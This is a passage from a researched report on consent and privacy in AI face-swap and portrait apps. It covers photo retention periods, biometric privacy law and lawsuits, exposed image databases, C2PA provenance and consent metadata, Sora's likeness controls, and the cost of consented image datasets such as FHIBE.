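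Another feature of the same app, Lensa's AI-Assistant, sends Ben's photo to OpenAI, which normally stores it for up to 30 days. Prisma Labs accepts no responsibility for how OpenAI keeps or deletes photos. Basic editing in Lensa, by contrast, happens on the user's phone.

The table compares how long three companies keep the photo and what they derive from it. The Remini entries come from Bending Spoons' *Privacy And Cookie Policy* for the web version of its photo app Remini and the company's *Privacy and Cookie Policy* (2024) for a second Remini website, which also sells people AI pictures of themselves.

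| Service | Uploaded photo | Face data or personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Lensa, Magic Avatars | Until the portraits are ready | Until the portraits are ready |
| Reface, face swaps | About 48 hours | Embeddings erased on the fourth day |
| Reface, AI avatars | 48 hours | Personal model kept for 31 days |
| Remini web app | 1 day, or up to 3 years if the user agrees to training | As long as necessary, and at most 10 years after the agreement ends |
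| Second Remini website | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |

The one-day limit for the Remini web app covers pictures, videos and recordings. The policy sets no short limit for face data, so Bending Spoons could keep the measurements of Ben's face after deleting his selfie if it considered them necessary for the service. The policy is also inconsistent about pictures, because another passage gives a limit of 14 days for people who haven't created an account or logged in.

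Ben cannot easily check whether a company keeps to these periods. In *Is Lensa safe?*, Pelegrin (2026) notes that no public outside audit confirms how Lensa deletes photos. Pelegrin writes for ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, but the point is fair. Companies can also change the periods. In its *Privacy Notice* (2021), Reface said it might store biometric data for three years if the user separately consented to its collection.

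Apps often keep the finished picture longer than the uploaded selfie. Lensa keeps portraits until the user deletes them or the account, and removing the app from a phone deletes neither.

### What Ben allows the company to do

AI Creativity, a Bending Spoons subsidiary, applies its *Remini Terms Of Service* to users outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Under these terms, Ben keeps whatever rights he has in his photo and gives the company a licence to use it to run and improve the service and to develop new technology. The company needs his prior consent to use the photo to improve machine-learning models.

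For the web app, agreeing to this also lets Bending Spoons examine and label his pictures. The company promises not to train on the face data of users in the United States but makes no such promise to users elsewhere.

Lensa's licence used to be much broader. According to Pelegrin, its December 2022 terms gave Prisma Labs a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to use, change and distribute what users uploaded. Users objected, and the company told TechTarget that it had updated its terms on 15 December to make them clearer. The current licence still lets Prisma Labs modify and distribute users' content and pass that right to others, but only to operate or improve Lensa. The licence ends when the user deletes the content from Lensa's library or closes the account.

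Something similar happened with Miaoya Camera, a Chinese portrait app that asked for at least 21 photos. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* reports that the app's first terms allowed unrestricted use of the generated pictures. After a public outcry, the company apologised and limited its use of the photos to making the user's avatar. Both companies made concessions under pressure, but users who had already uploaded photos had agreed to the earlier terms.

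### When a face measurement counts as biometric data

The Illinois General Assembly (2008) passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act partly because concern about biometrics was discouraging people from transactions that used them. The Act covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs. An app can therefore store Ben's selfie without coming under the Act, but may come under it if it measures his face from the selfie.

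Before taking the measurement, the company must tell the person being measured, in writing, what it is for and how long it will be kept. The company must also get a written release, which can be signed electronically, and publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after the person's last interaction with the company. Someone whose rights a company violates can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving any other harm. Since 2024, a company that repeatedly scans the same person in the same way owes that person only one such payment.

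The Act excludes descriptions of tattoos, height and weight, so it gives Ana little protection once only her body remains in the picture. But the software normally has to locate and measure her face to replace it with Ben's. If the Act applied to the app maker's work on her picture, Ana could argue that the app maker needed her written release too.

App makers have a defence if their measurements can't identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a man who didn't use Facebook sued because the company had analysed his face in photos his friends uploaded. The Ninth Circuit rejected his claim because the numbers Facebook had computed couldn't identify him. A face-swap company could make the same argument about numbers it uses only to draw a face. A Reface user could answer that the company describes its embeddings as unique to each face, although no one can get a name from a unique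 set of numbers without matching it to another picture.

The EU's test depends more on why a company processes the data. The GDPR defines biometric data as data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Its strictest rules apply when a company processes such data to identify someone uniquely, which generally requires explicit consent or another special justification. An app that measures Ben's face only to draw it may fall outside those rules, but his selfie and the measurements are still personal data, and he can ask the company to erase them.

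Bending Spoons has taken both positions. For the Remini web app, the company treats processing faces as necessary to perform its contract with the user. For the second website, it relies on consent under the GDPR's special rules, even though it says neither service identifies people. Relying on consent is safer for the company and gives Ben a clearer right to change his mind.

### Lawsuits over uploaded faces

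Lensa users filed a proposed class action against Prisma Labs in February 2023 under the Illinois Act. According to Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs*, they alleged that the company had measured their faces and trained a model on the results without the required notice, release and destruction schedule.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California sent *Flora v. Prisma Labs, Inc* (2023) to arbitration on 8 August. The users had accepted an arbitration clause in Lensa's terms, and Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds That Plaintiffs Must Arbitrate Their BIPA Claims* (2023) explains that the court didn't consider the clause unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. The court didn't decide whether Lensa had broken the Illinois Act.

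In *Acaley v. Vimeo*, a user of a video-editing app made similar allegations about face scans, but the judge refused to order arbitration, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Arbitration of BIPA Class Action* reports. Vimeo's terms exempted invasion-of-privacy claims from arbitration, and the judge held that the user's claim was one. So whether a user can go to court may depend on a clause in the app's terms, which few people read before uploading a selfie.

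AI Creativity also requires individual arbitration and bars class actions for most disputes with Remini users outside Europe, but users can opt out within 30 days of accepting the terms. Opting out would take Ben little effort and preserve his option to join a class action, which matters because few people would sue alone over $1,000.

### The GenNomis exposure

Deletion periods matter because companies sometimes leave stored pictures open to anyone. In 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found a database belonging to GenNomis, an image generator from the South Korean company AI-NOMIS that offered face swapping and "nudify" tools. The database held 93,485 image and JSON files (47.8 gigabytes) and had no password or encryption, according to Biometric Update's *The deeper harms of deepfakes*.

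Nearly all the images in the limited sample Fowler viewed were explicit. Some appeared to show very young people, and others portrayed celebrities as children. The Register's *GenAI website goes dark after explicit fakes exposed* (2025) adds that the JSON files, which store data as text, recorded what users had typed and linked to the images they got back. A few days after Fowler reported the problem, both companies' websites went offline and the database disappeared.

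In his account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Fowler says he didn't know whether GenNomis or a contractor managed the database, how long it had been exposed or whether anyone else had opened it. He saw no user data or personally identifying information. That is only partly reassuring, because an acquaintance could recognise an uploaded face in a face-swapped picture without an account name. The Daily Dot points out that nobody knows whether the people shown had agreed to appear in nude images.

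In December of that year, *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* (Fowler, 2025) reported another open database, with 1,099,985 image and video records from a different AI image tool. A third exposure involved ClarityCheck, a people-search service. It left more than nine million image files open while telling people who uploaded photos that their searches were "private and secure", according to Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026). A separate fault exposed email addresses and phone numbers.

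Fowler searches for unprotected databases, so we can't use his finds to estimate what share of apps leak. But they show that a promise of privacy is weak evidence of security. A company that has actually deleted Ben's selfie can't expose it later, which is the best reason to prefer an app with a short retention period.

### Publishing a composite with a stolen template

If the app maker copied Ana's picture from a website without permission and Ben posts the composite, the photographer could have a copyright claim against both Ben and the app maker, even if Ben believed the app had licensed the picture. In the United States, ignorance is not a defence to ordinary copyright infringement, but a court can reduce statutory damages to as little as $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to know the work was infringing.

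Ana would have a harder time suing Ben, because he is sharing a picture with friends and many publicity laws cover only commercial use. California's section 3344 also requires that he use her likeness knowingly. His position would be worse if he used the composite to advertise his business, or kept it online after Ana showed him that the body was hers.

Remini's terms put much of this risk on users. AI Creativity, the company behind Remini, counts both what users upload and what they receive as "User-Generated Content". Users promise that this content won't violate anyone's rights and agree to cover the company's losses and legal costs if it does. The company does not warrant that its service is free of infringement, and it accepts no liability for third-party material.

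If these terms applied to a template the company supplied, Ben would have to vouch for a picture he had no way to check. He could reply that the template was the company's own content, which its terms treat separately from users' content, and that only the company could check the release. Consumer law may also limit how far a company can shift responsibility for its own mistakes onto a customer. But he would have to make these arguments after someone had complained.

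An ordinary user seems unlikely to be sued. In the Chinese template cases and the Reface litigation, the claimants sued the company that built the catalogue, which had more money and had used many pictures. Ben is much more likely to have his post taken down than to have to pay damages.

### A body or scene the uploader didn't choose

Ben can usually see the scene in a face-swap template before he adds his face, but with a portrait generator he may see it only afterwards. Prisma Labs' *Lensa's Magic Avatars Explained* describes how Stable Diffusion, by default, generates a random person when a prompt mentions a human. Retraining on the user's photos gives that person the user's face, but the model still has to supply a body, clothes and a pose.

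Pelegrin recounts that a journalist for MIT Technology Review uploaded ordinary photos to Lensa and got back 100 avatars, of which 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in highly sexualised poses. Other users said that Lensa had changed or softened their racial features. We can't estimate a rate for all users from one person's results, but 30 unwanted pictures out of 100 is too many to dismiss as an occasional glitch. Prisma Labs has since added filters for sexual content.

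Someone who uploads a photo to get a portrait hasn't consented to a nude image. Platforms' duty to remove such images would help her only if someone published them. Until then, she depends on the app's filters and on being able to delete the results, which may be stored on a company server as soon as the app makes them.

### When the face belongs to someone else

If Ben uploads a photo of his colleague Clara, she or her legally authorised representative must give the release that the Illinois Act requires. In *Zellmer*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the Act can protect people who never used the service, although the man who sued lost. Explicit consent under the GDPR must also come from Clara. An app that asks only the account holder to tick a box therefore has no consent from anyone else in the photo.

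Clara may have a better route to court than Ben, because she never accepted the app's arbitration clause. She could also complain about Ben, because Remini's terms prohibit uploads that violate another person's privacy or publicity rights. The Beijing court ruled for Cheng after a fellow group member altered his profile photo, which shows that a person can sue the individual who made the picture as well as the company.

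An app could try to prevent this by checking that Ben is the person in the photo. In a liveness check, he blinks or turns his head in front of the camera to show that a real person is there. This doesn't show whose photo he uploaded, so the app also has to compare his live face with the one in the photo. An identity check also requires a government document.

Together, liveness checks and face matching would stop most casual misuse, such as Ben uploading Clara's picture from her social media page. They are weaker against determined criminals. BTW Media describes four people in Guangzhou who bought strangers' photos and used AI to turn them into videos of nodding, blinking faces that passed face checks on other apps. A court convicted them of illegally handling more than 2,000 pieces of personal information. The checks would also block some harmless pictures, such as a group portrait with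 consenting friends or a restored photo of a dead grandparent, unless the app offered another way to confirm permission.

These checks collect more sensitive data than the selfie alone. Incode, which verifies people's identities for other companies, handles government documents and face scans. Its rival Persona is more specific about deletion. Under its *Processor Privacy Policy*, Persona deletes personal data by default as soon as the check produces a result, but client companies can have it keep identity scans longer to investigate fraud. Because these checks compare faces to establish who someone is, they also fall under the Illinois Act and the GDPR's special rules much more clearly than face swaps do.

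Requiring a government document seems excessive for most portrait apps. The app needs to check that the face in front of the camera matches the one in the photo, which it can do without Ben's name or address. If his phone makes the comparison and sends only the result, the check needn't create another database of faces that could be exposed. It still wouldn't show whether Ana consented, because it examines only the face being added to her body.

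## Can a picture carry a record of what its subject agreed to?

Ben could find out whether Ana agreed to let her picture be used as a template if the picture came with a reliable record of her permission. Provenance standards can already record much of a picture's history, including its use as input to an AI model. They are much worse at recording what Ana agreed to, because photographers, agencies and publishers fill in most of the permission fields.

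### How Content Credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a collaboration of more than 300 organisations and individuals, publishes a standard for provenance records called Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or AI tool that supports the standard can attach a signed record, or manifest, to each file it produces. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes the parts of a manifest:

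- Assertions are individual statements about the file, for example that a program opened it and edited the face.
- The claim ties those assertions together in one structure.
- The claim signature is a digital signature that the signer makes with a private key.

One assertion must contain a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. If someone later changes the file, the code no longer matches and checking software reports the problem. The software also checks whether the signer's certificate comes from a trusted issuer. In January 2024, C2PA introduced a default trust list intended for hardware and software, not people. The signature on Ben's composite would therefore show which app made it, but it wouldn't be Ben's own signature, and nobody would have asked Ana to sign.

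A manifest can also list the files that went into a picture, which C2PA calls ingredients. A parent is an ingredient that a program opened and edited. A component is an ingredient placed into the picture, such as a generated background. The label "inputTo" marks an ingredient given to a computational process, such as an AI model, to help make or change the picture.

Ana's photograph could be a parent or an input, depending on the tool. A face-swapping app edits the photograph, so it is the parent. A generator that makes a new picture from her pose or clothes uses the photograph as an input. C2PA requires a matching "opened" action for a parent but no particular action for an input, because it treats inputs as context rather than material the picture derives from. This makes sense for a text prompt but less sense for a reference picture that carries Ana's hair, clothes and possibly her face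 into the result.

The "inputTo" label also covers datasets used to train the model, so a reader may need the accompanying description to tell whether an item was an input or training data. C2PA recommends listing reference pictures but does not require it. If the app maker left Ana's photograph out of the record, the signature on the composite could still be valid.

### A record for Ben's composite

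If the photographer and the app maker both used Content Credentials, someone who opened Ben's composite in checking software might see a record like this fictional one. The last two rows use fields from other organisations.

| | Ana's photograph | The app's template | Ben's composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | The photographer's software | The app | The app |
| Made from | A camera capture | Parent: Ana's photograph | Parent: the template. Input: Ben's selfie |
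| Changes | None | Cropped | AI replaced the face inside a marked rectangle |
| Model release | On file, number 2041 | See photograph | See photograph |
| Use as AI input | Constrained: no new face without the agency's permission | See photograph | See photograph |

The viewer could verify that nobody had changed the composite since the app signed it, and that the app had named the template as its parent. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source tools for the standard, explains that a new file carries the manifests of its ingredients, so the viewer could then follow the record back to Ana's photograph.

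The marked rectangle would show which part of the picture the app had changed. C2PA gives a similar example for video, in which AI replaces the face of "Speaker A" between 32.5 and 47 seconds. Marking the area is optional, because some editing tools don't work with clearly defined regions.

The viewer couldn't verify Ana's permission in the same way. The release number would show that the photographer had claimed to have a release, but not what it covered or whether Ana had signed it. The viewer would also see that a new face needed the agency's permission, but not whether the agency had given it.

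A complete record could also expose Ana. An ingredient's entry can include a thumbnail, so the record of a composite that hides her face might still show it. If the composite were pornographic, anyone who opened the record could see whose body it was. The record could expose Ben's original selfie in the same way.

C2PA warns that AI inputs may contain personal information. It tells tool makers to get the prompt author's consent before embedding a prompt, but gives no matching instruction about a person shown in a reference picture. The specification allows redaction, so an app maker could remove Ana's thumbnail and keep a reference number that only the agency could connect to her.

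### Who can record permission?

C2PA's standard once included an assertion about permission for training and data mining. Version 2.0 removed that assertion and also removed identified people from certain metadata. C2PA (2026) confirmed in January that such permissions are outside its scope, although other groups can add their own fields.

#### Photo metadata

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), an association of news agencies and publishers, maintains the standard fields that photographers and picture editors embed in photographs. These fields include Model Release Status and Model Release Id. The status values come from the PLUS Coalition, which standardises picture-licensing terms. The status values indicate whether a picture has unlimited releases, limited or incomplete releases, or no releases, or whether a release isn't applicable.

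A photographer might mark Ana's 2008 release as unlimited even though the release never mentions AI. The field only summarises the paperwork, so it can't settle the dispute over whether "altered or modified" covers face replacement. Ana also doesn't help fill in the field, so any mistake the photographer makes could be passed on with the picture without her knowledge.

In 2023 IPTC added a Data Mining field because picture owners wanted to prohibit AI training, according to IPTC's *Exclude images from generative AI* (2023). The options listed by Camera Bits, which makes the photo software Photo Mechanic, include a ban on all AI training, a ban on generative AI training and a general prohibition. None specifically mentions using a picture as an input. Another option refers readers to a field for other constraints, where a photographer could write "no face replacement", but an app might not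 be able to interpret that note automatically.

Some photographers can't easily use the field. In the forum thread *Add metadata option for IPTC field Data Mining*, still active in February 2026, a user complained that Adobe's main photo programs, Lightroom and Photoshop, didn't let people fill in the field.

#### The AI inference entry

The Creator Assertions Working Group, which develops additions to Content Credentials, maintains a version of the assertion that C2PA dropped. Its draft *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) has separate entries for data mining, generative AI training, other AI training and AI inference. Inference means using a file as input to a trained model "for the purposes of inferring a result", which includes Ben's face swap.

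The definition of inference also covers software that describes a picture to a blind person. A photographer who objected only to face swaps could mark inference as "constrained" and explain the limit, or create a custom entry. If there is no explanation, software must treat "constrained" as "not allowed".

People who want permission for a constrained use may contact the "rights holder, author, or signer", and Ana may be none of these. The working group's identity assertion documents the role of a content creator, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions*. The group's project list, on the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Creator Assertions* page, has no separate specification for the consent of people in a picture.

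#### Really Simple Licensing

*Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (RSL Technical Steering Committee, 2025) lets publishers attach machine-readable terms to websites and individual files. It distinguishes training from "ai-input", which includes using content to produce generative AI responses. A publisher could therefore allow a developer to train on Ana's picture but prohibit an app from using it as a template. If terms with the same scope conflict, the prohibition takes precedence.

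A publisher can also charge each time its content contributes to an AI output and require reports of those uses. An AI company that can't supply the reports must treat the use as unlicensed. A template app's reports could show how often people had used Ana's body. But the reports and the money would go to the publisher or its representative, and Ana would benefit only if she had a separate agreement.

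The specification's closest thing to a record of Ana's consent is an optional warranty called "privacy-consent". A licensor that includes this warranty promises that it has the required consents for personal data in the picture. This is more useful than a copyright statement alone, but it is still the licensor's promise and not a statement from Ana.

#### A registry for people

RSL Media, a nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, has adapted this approach for people's identities. According to Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), people can mark uses of their name, image, likeness, voice and movement as allowed, allowed with terms or prohibited. Ana could therefore cover a dance as well as her face. Her declaration applies wherever her identity appears, not only at one web address.

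RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026) announced the opening of a free public registry on 23 June. A month earlier, the technical specification was public but not final, according to heise's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems*.

Unlike the other schemes, the registry would let Ana make the declaration herself. But a new entry wouldn't by itself cancel a release she had already signed. If she prohibited AI use in the registry and the photographer's release permitted it, the app maker would still have to decide which applied to this picture. Not having an entry wouldn't show that she had consented either, since most people may never have heard of the registry.

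| Field or scheme | Who normally sets it | Does it address input use? | Whose permission does it express? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model release fields | Photographer or agency | No | The source person's, as reported by someone else |
| Data Mining field | Photographer or copyright owner | Not by name | The copyright owner's |
| Creator Assertions Working Group | Creator or publisher | Yes, as AI inference | Usually the copyright holder's |
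| RSL | Publisher | Yes | The publisher's, with an optional promise about privacy consent |
| RSL Media registry | The person registering | Yes, through permissions for AI use of their identity | The source person's own |

An app maker may find different permissions in different places, such as a website's licence and the metadata inside Ana's photograph. RSL's rule for conflicts can't settle that disagreement because it applies only to RSL terms. W3C's *ODRL Profile AI Vocabulary*, an early draft from the web standards body, cites an analysis that found the competing vocabularies for expressing permissions "divergent, fragmented, and imbalanced".

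### Intact, true and still valid

If checking software reports a valid record for Ben's composite, that means the signed file and record are intact and the signer's certificate is trusted. C2PA (2025) states that Content Credentials don't show whether the information is "true".

For example, an app could label Ben's composite as made by a model without existing media as a primary input. The label would be false, because the app started with Ana's photograph, but the signature would still be valid. Ana could use her original photograph to challenge the label, and the signature would help show which app applied it.

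C2PA has a readable text format for exporting the information in a signed manifest, but C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* describes this version as "not independently verifiable". Someone investigating the composite should therefore check the signed manifest itself rather than rely on a screenshot or a copy of its text.

Even a true record can become outdated. Suppose Ana agreed to the template in January and validly withdrew her permission in June. The record of her January agreement could still be intact and true, but the app would no longer have her consent. C2PA's trusted time stamps can show that the record existed in January and keep it valid after the signing certificate expires. This helps preserve the history but doesn't extend Ana's consent.

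To learn about Ana's withdrawal, the app maker would need to check a source that can change. RSL requires companies to recheck licence terms after 30 days unless the publisher sets a different period. If the agency updated its terms when Ana withdrew, an app maker that followed this rule would find out within a month. Ben might not, because he already has the finished composite and may never check the agency's terms.

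The Creator Assertions Working Group has also considered how to supply new or updated credentials after publication, but the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* describes this as an open question. *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU* (Newman, 2026) reports that RSL Media's registry would generate timestamped records of consent and later uses. Such a record could help establish what Ana permitted when the app made the template, but it couldn't show that the app maker had respected a later withdrawal unless the app maker checked again.

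### How often do the records survive?

Very few pictures on publishers' websites have Content Credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that a survey running to 1 July 2026 found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate and one belonged to a picture that had changed after signing. Such changes usually happen when a website's delivery system recompresses the file.

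Four of the 15 pictures came from IPTC's own website, and OpenAI had signed six of them, so the records were even rarer among ordinary publishers' photographs than the total suggests. Permission records were rarer still. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* reports that IPTC itself was the only one of 502 publishers to use the working group's assertion.

These figures don't show how often websites remove records, because most of the pictures may never have had one. They also come from publishers' websites, not from the social networks where many composites circulate.

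C2PA says that a picture's metadata is commonly removed or damaged on social media. Platforms often change a picture's size or quality, which alters the file even when viewers can't see a difference. The problem is older than AI labels. IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* (2016) found that some of the most popular platforms removed copyright and identification data after upload.

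More recent tests have mainly examined whether platforms use the records to recognise AI content. OpenAI said it added Content Credentials to every video from its Sora app. Washington Post tests, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, found that the industry wasn't using the standard. Sora also added a visible watermark, but services for removing it soon appeared.

In IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Pinterest and LinkedIn tied for the best result. Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's, while LinkedIn recognised content from OpenAI and Google but missed Meta's. OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Meta put its label in ordinary photo metadata.

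These results show that Ana couldn't rely on a record reaching Ben's viewers, even if every earlier party had completed it correctly. Showing what she agreed to is also harder than recognising AI content. The results are poor evidence for a precise removal rate, because a platform might keep a record without displaying it, or read it and then delete it.

### Restoring a lost record

C2PA supports using watermarks and fingerprints to find a manifest after a platform has removed it. An invisible watermark hides an identifier in the picture, which software can use to look up a copy of the manifest in an online repository. A fingerprint is a code calculated from the picture's content. It can match near-duplicates without adding anything to the picture.

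Both methods work only if someone has already stored the manifest in a repository. There is no single C2PA repository, and each operator can set its own privacy rules. C2PA's 2025 explanation gives no success rates for either method, so it doesn't show how often they would restore the link between a composite and its source.

The odds of tracing a new picture back to Ana's photograph probably depend on how the app uses the photograph. If the app changes only her face, a watermark elsewhere in the picture may survive. If it extracts a pose skeleton and generates a new picture, the watermark is lost with the original pixels. A fingerprint could match an ordinary face swap to Ana's photograph by the room, clothes and composition, but it would help little if the app kept only her pose.

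A fingerprint match can also retrieve the wrong record. If software matched Ben's composite to Ana's original photograph, it might return the manifest for the photograph, which wouldn't mention the face swap. C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches because they may be approximate. The mistaken match could still help Ana, since it would lead the reviewer to the source picture.

### Matching people, bodies and scenes

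Looking up Ana's preferences in a registry is useful only if someone already knows she is in the picture. A face-matching service can identify her by comparing measurements of her face with those of faces in other pictures. It reports close matches, which a person can review.

This works much better for someone whose face an app has copied than for someone whose face it has replaced. Chen and colleagues found in tests that a face swap prevents most face matches but leaves the body about as easy to match as before.

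Searching for the scene could fill much of this gap. Ana or her agency could supply the original photograph, and software could look for pictures with the same room, clothes, pose and camera angle. Takedown Piracy's video fingerprints already do something similar for adult films. The software would look for reuse of one particular picture, so it wouldn't have to identify Ana in every picture on the internet.

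Body or gait matching could help when an editor has changed both the face and the room, but it has greater drawbacks. Many people have similar builds, so a search of a large collection would produce many wrong matches. A company would also need to build another sensitive database, containing measurements of people's bodies or movements, which it could misuse or expose.

When the original picture is available, scene matching is a better first step than matching tattoos or bodies. A distinctive tattoo or body match could then support the result, with a person comparing the two pictures before anyone removes the composite. Neither method is likely to work reliably if the tool kept only an ordinary pose from the original.

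Face matching could still protect Ana if the app maker used it before replacing her face. The app maker has the original photograph at that point and could compare it with a registry that supports face searches. If Ana had enrolled and prohibited this use, the app maker could find her entry before offering the template to Ben. A social network that receives only the finished composite would be searching with Ben's face and might never find Ana's entry.

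## What rules would protect both the uploader and the person in the source picture?

The app maker has both Ana's original photograph and Ben's selfie, and it chooses which pictures go into its catalogue. It can therefore check both people's permission before it makes a composite. Nobody who handles the composite later is as well placed to check, which is a strong reason to give the app maker most of the duties.

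Rules that protect both people would have to meet seven requirements:

- Ana's permission mentions template use, so she knows that strangers will put their faces on her body.
- The form asks about sexual and political uses separately, and she can refuse either without losing the rest of the job.
- She receives payment for template use as well as for posing.
- She can withdraw without returning the money.
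- Each file carries a reference number that leads to the current state of her permission.
- The app collects only what it needs from Ben to make the composite and confirm that the face is his.
- Ana has a remedy even if nobody recognises her.

Some of these requirements conflict. Customers want a template to stay available, while Ana wants to be able to withdraw it. A file that proves her permission could also reveal who she is, and an app can't confirm that the face is Ben's without measuring it.

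### Specific opt-in releases

On a specific release, Ana would answer separate questions about ordinary, sexual and political templates. People who aren't models need specific releases too. Preminger and Kugler quote a Pennsylvania State University form that gives the university an irrevocable right to "adapt" and "modify" photographs and video of speakers. A visiting lecturer who signs it has arguably agreed to as much as Ana did.

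New York's Fashion Workers Act already requires a model's management company to get her specific consent for digital replicas, separately from the agreement to represent her, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York State Enacts Fashion Workers Act* (2025). New York State's *N.Y. Lab. Law § 1037* (2024), which covers the companies that hire models, deals with nudity and digital replicas in separate clauses, so agreeing to a replica doesn't settle whether a model has agreed to nude work.

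The Act also limits what a single permission covers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Hiring Models in New York* explains that a client needs new approval for a later campaign unless the first approval expressly covered it. Since June 2025, management companies have not been able to use an old power of attorney to approve replicas on a model's behalf. A client that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of $3,000 the first time and $5,000 after that, which a large brand could easily afford.

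Preminger and Kugler have drafted a sentence that would add their rule to publicity statutes: a license would cover a realistic digital replica only if it specifically mentioned one. Ana would need a broader version, because Ben's composite may not count as a replica of her. Legislators could add "or the use of a person's body or performance under another identity".

If Ana agreed only to ordinary templates, an app that followed her release would offer Ben her picture for a holiday portrait but not for a campaign poster. He could rely on the app's licence for the portrait because she had agreed to that kind of use. But a release can't stop an app maker from copying her picture from a website without checking whether she signed one.

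### Notice and removal

Under a removal system, Ana reports a composite and the platform or app takes it down. She doesn't need a contract with whoever made it, so removal can work even when the maker ignored every earlier rule. The main weakness is that she has to find the composite first.

The US 48-hour removal procedure covers only intimate pictures of identifiable people. A broader version could let Ana prove her claim with the original photograph, even if viewers can't identify her from the composite. It should also require the app to remove the template itself.

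Ben needs some protection too. He may lose a picture he paid for because of the app maker's mistake, or because someone with a similar build wrongly thinks the body is hers. The platform should tell him why it removed the post and let him reply, and the app should refund him if it had no right to offer the template. Requiring claimants to provide the original photograph would also discourage false claims.

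### Likeness permissions in Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora had a permission system for people's likenesses, first called cameos and later characters. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), people decided who could use their character and could revoke access at any time. They could view, delete or report any video that included it, even other users' unpublished drafts. They could also turn on stricter limits, for example on major changes to their appearance or on embarrassing situations.

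Users could also turn pets and objects into characters. eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* reports that they could keep such a character to themselves, share it with mutual followers or open it to everyone. Similar settings could work for templates, although Ana would also need to choose which kinds of use to allow.

The feature gave less protection to people who hadn't joined it. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter complained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, 2025). Users had also made deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. After he raised concerns, he joined OpenAI, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agency groups in a statement on protecting voices and likenesses (MacRumors, *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity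 Deepfake Concerns*, 2025). Ana probably wouldn't have a union and agents to press her case, as Cranston did.

OpenAI published its account of these controls on 23 March 2026. The next day it announced that it was closing the app, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The app became unavailable on 26 April. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the planned end of outside developers' access to the model, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable work. The closure is therefore not evidence that the permission system failed. Civil society groups complained that people harmed by the app's videos still had no redress (Field, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, 2026). Closing an app can remove its controls while copies of its videos keep circulating.

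If Ben had enrolled his own face in Sora, he would have had good control over its use there. Ana would have had much less, because anyone who uploaded a photo of other people only had to attest that those people had consented. An app could instead give her a character-style account for her template. But showing her every draft would let a stranger see Ben's private pictures, so she should see only how many composites users have made, what kinds, and which ones they have published.

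### Libraries of consented or synthetic templates

An app could avoid much of this trouble by using only pictures whose subjects agreed to become templates. The best evidence on what that would involve comes from FHIBE, Sony AI's collection of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). It was built for another purpose, to let developers test whether software that analyses pictures of people works equally well for different groups.

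The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) prohibits users from making derivative works from FHIBE's pictures or training AI on them, except to detect or reduce bias, so Ben's app couldn't use them. FHIBE is useful here as a test of paid consent that people can withdraw.

#### How Sony AI obtained consent

Sony AI hired outside companies to recruit adults, who had to pass a short English test because the forms were in English. Before signing, people learned the pay range, that the pictures would be public, and that someone might misuse them for deepfakes or for commercial or political purposes. Xiang and colleagues told the companies not to reward people for recruiting others and not to guide them through the consent forms, in case they felt rushed. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

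This care was expensive. The team collected 28,703 pictures for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, but threw out almost two-thirds of them. Problems with consent or copyright forms alone ruled out 5,855. Collection therefore cost about $30 for each picture that Sony AI published. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to roughly $74 per published picture. This total excludes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers over two to three years.

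Paying people also gave some of them a reason to submit pictures of someone else. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 pictures because they suspected that the submitter might not be the person shown. They then searched for a random sample of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 (3.5%) online. Some of the 14 may have posted their own pictures, so 3.5% isn't a measured fraud rate. Still, a signed form and a payment don't prove that the right person signed. A template library should check the seller's live face against the picture, because a stranger could otherwise sell Ana's photograph as their own.

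#### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

Anyone pictured in FHIBE can withdraw by email or through its website and keep their payment. Hutiri and Hoag describe a 30-day process in which Sony AI confirms the person's identity, publishes a new version without the pictures and tells everyone who downloaded the old version to delete it. Sony AI keeps a list of these users so it can reach them. It also promises not to keep anyone's data for more than 20 years.

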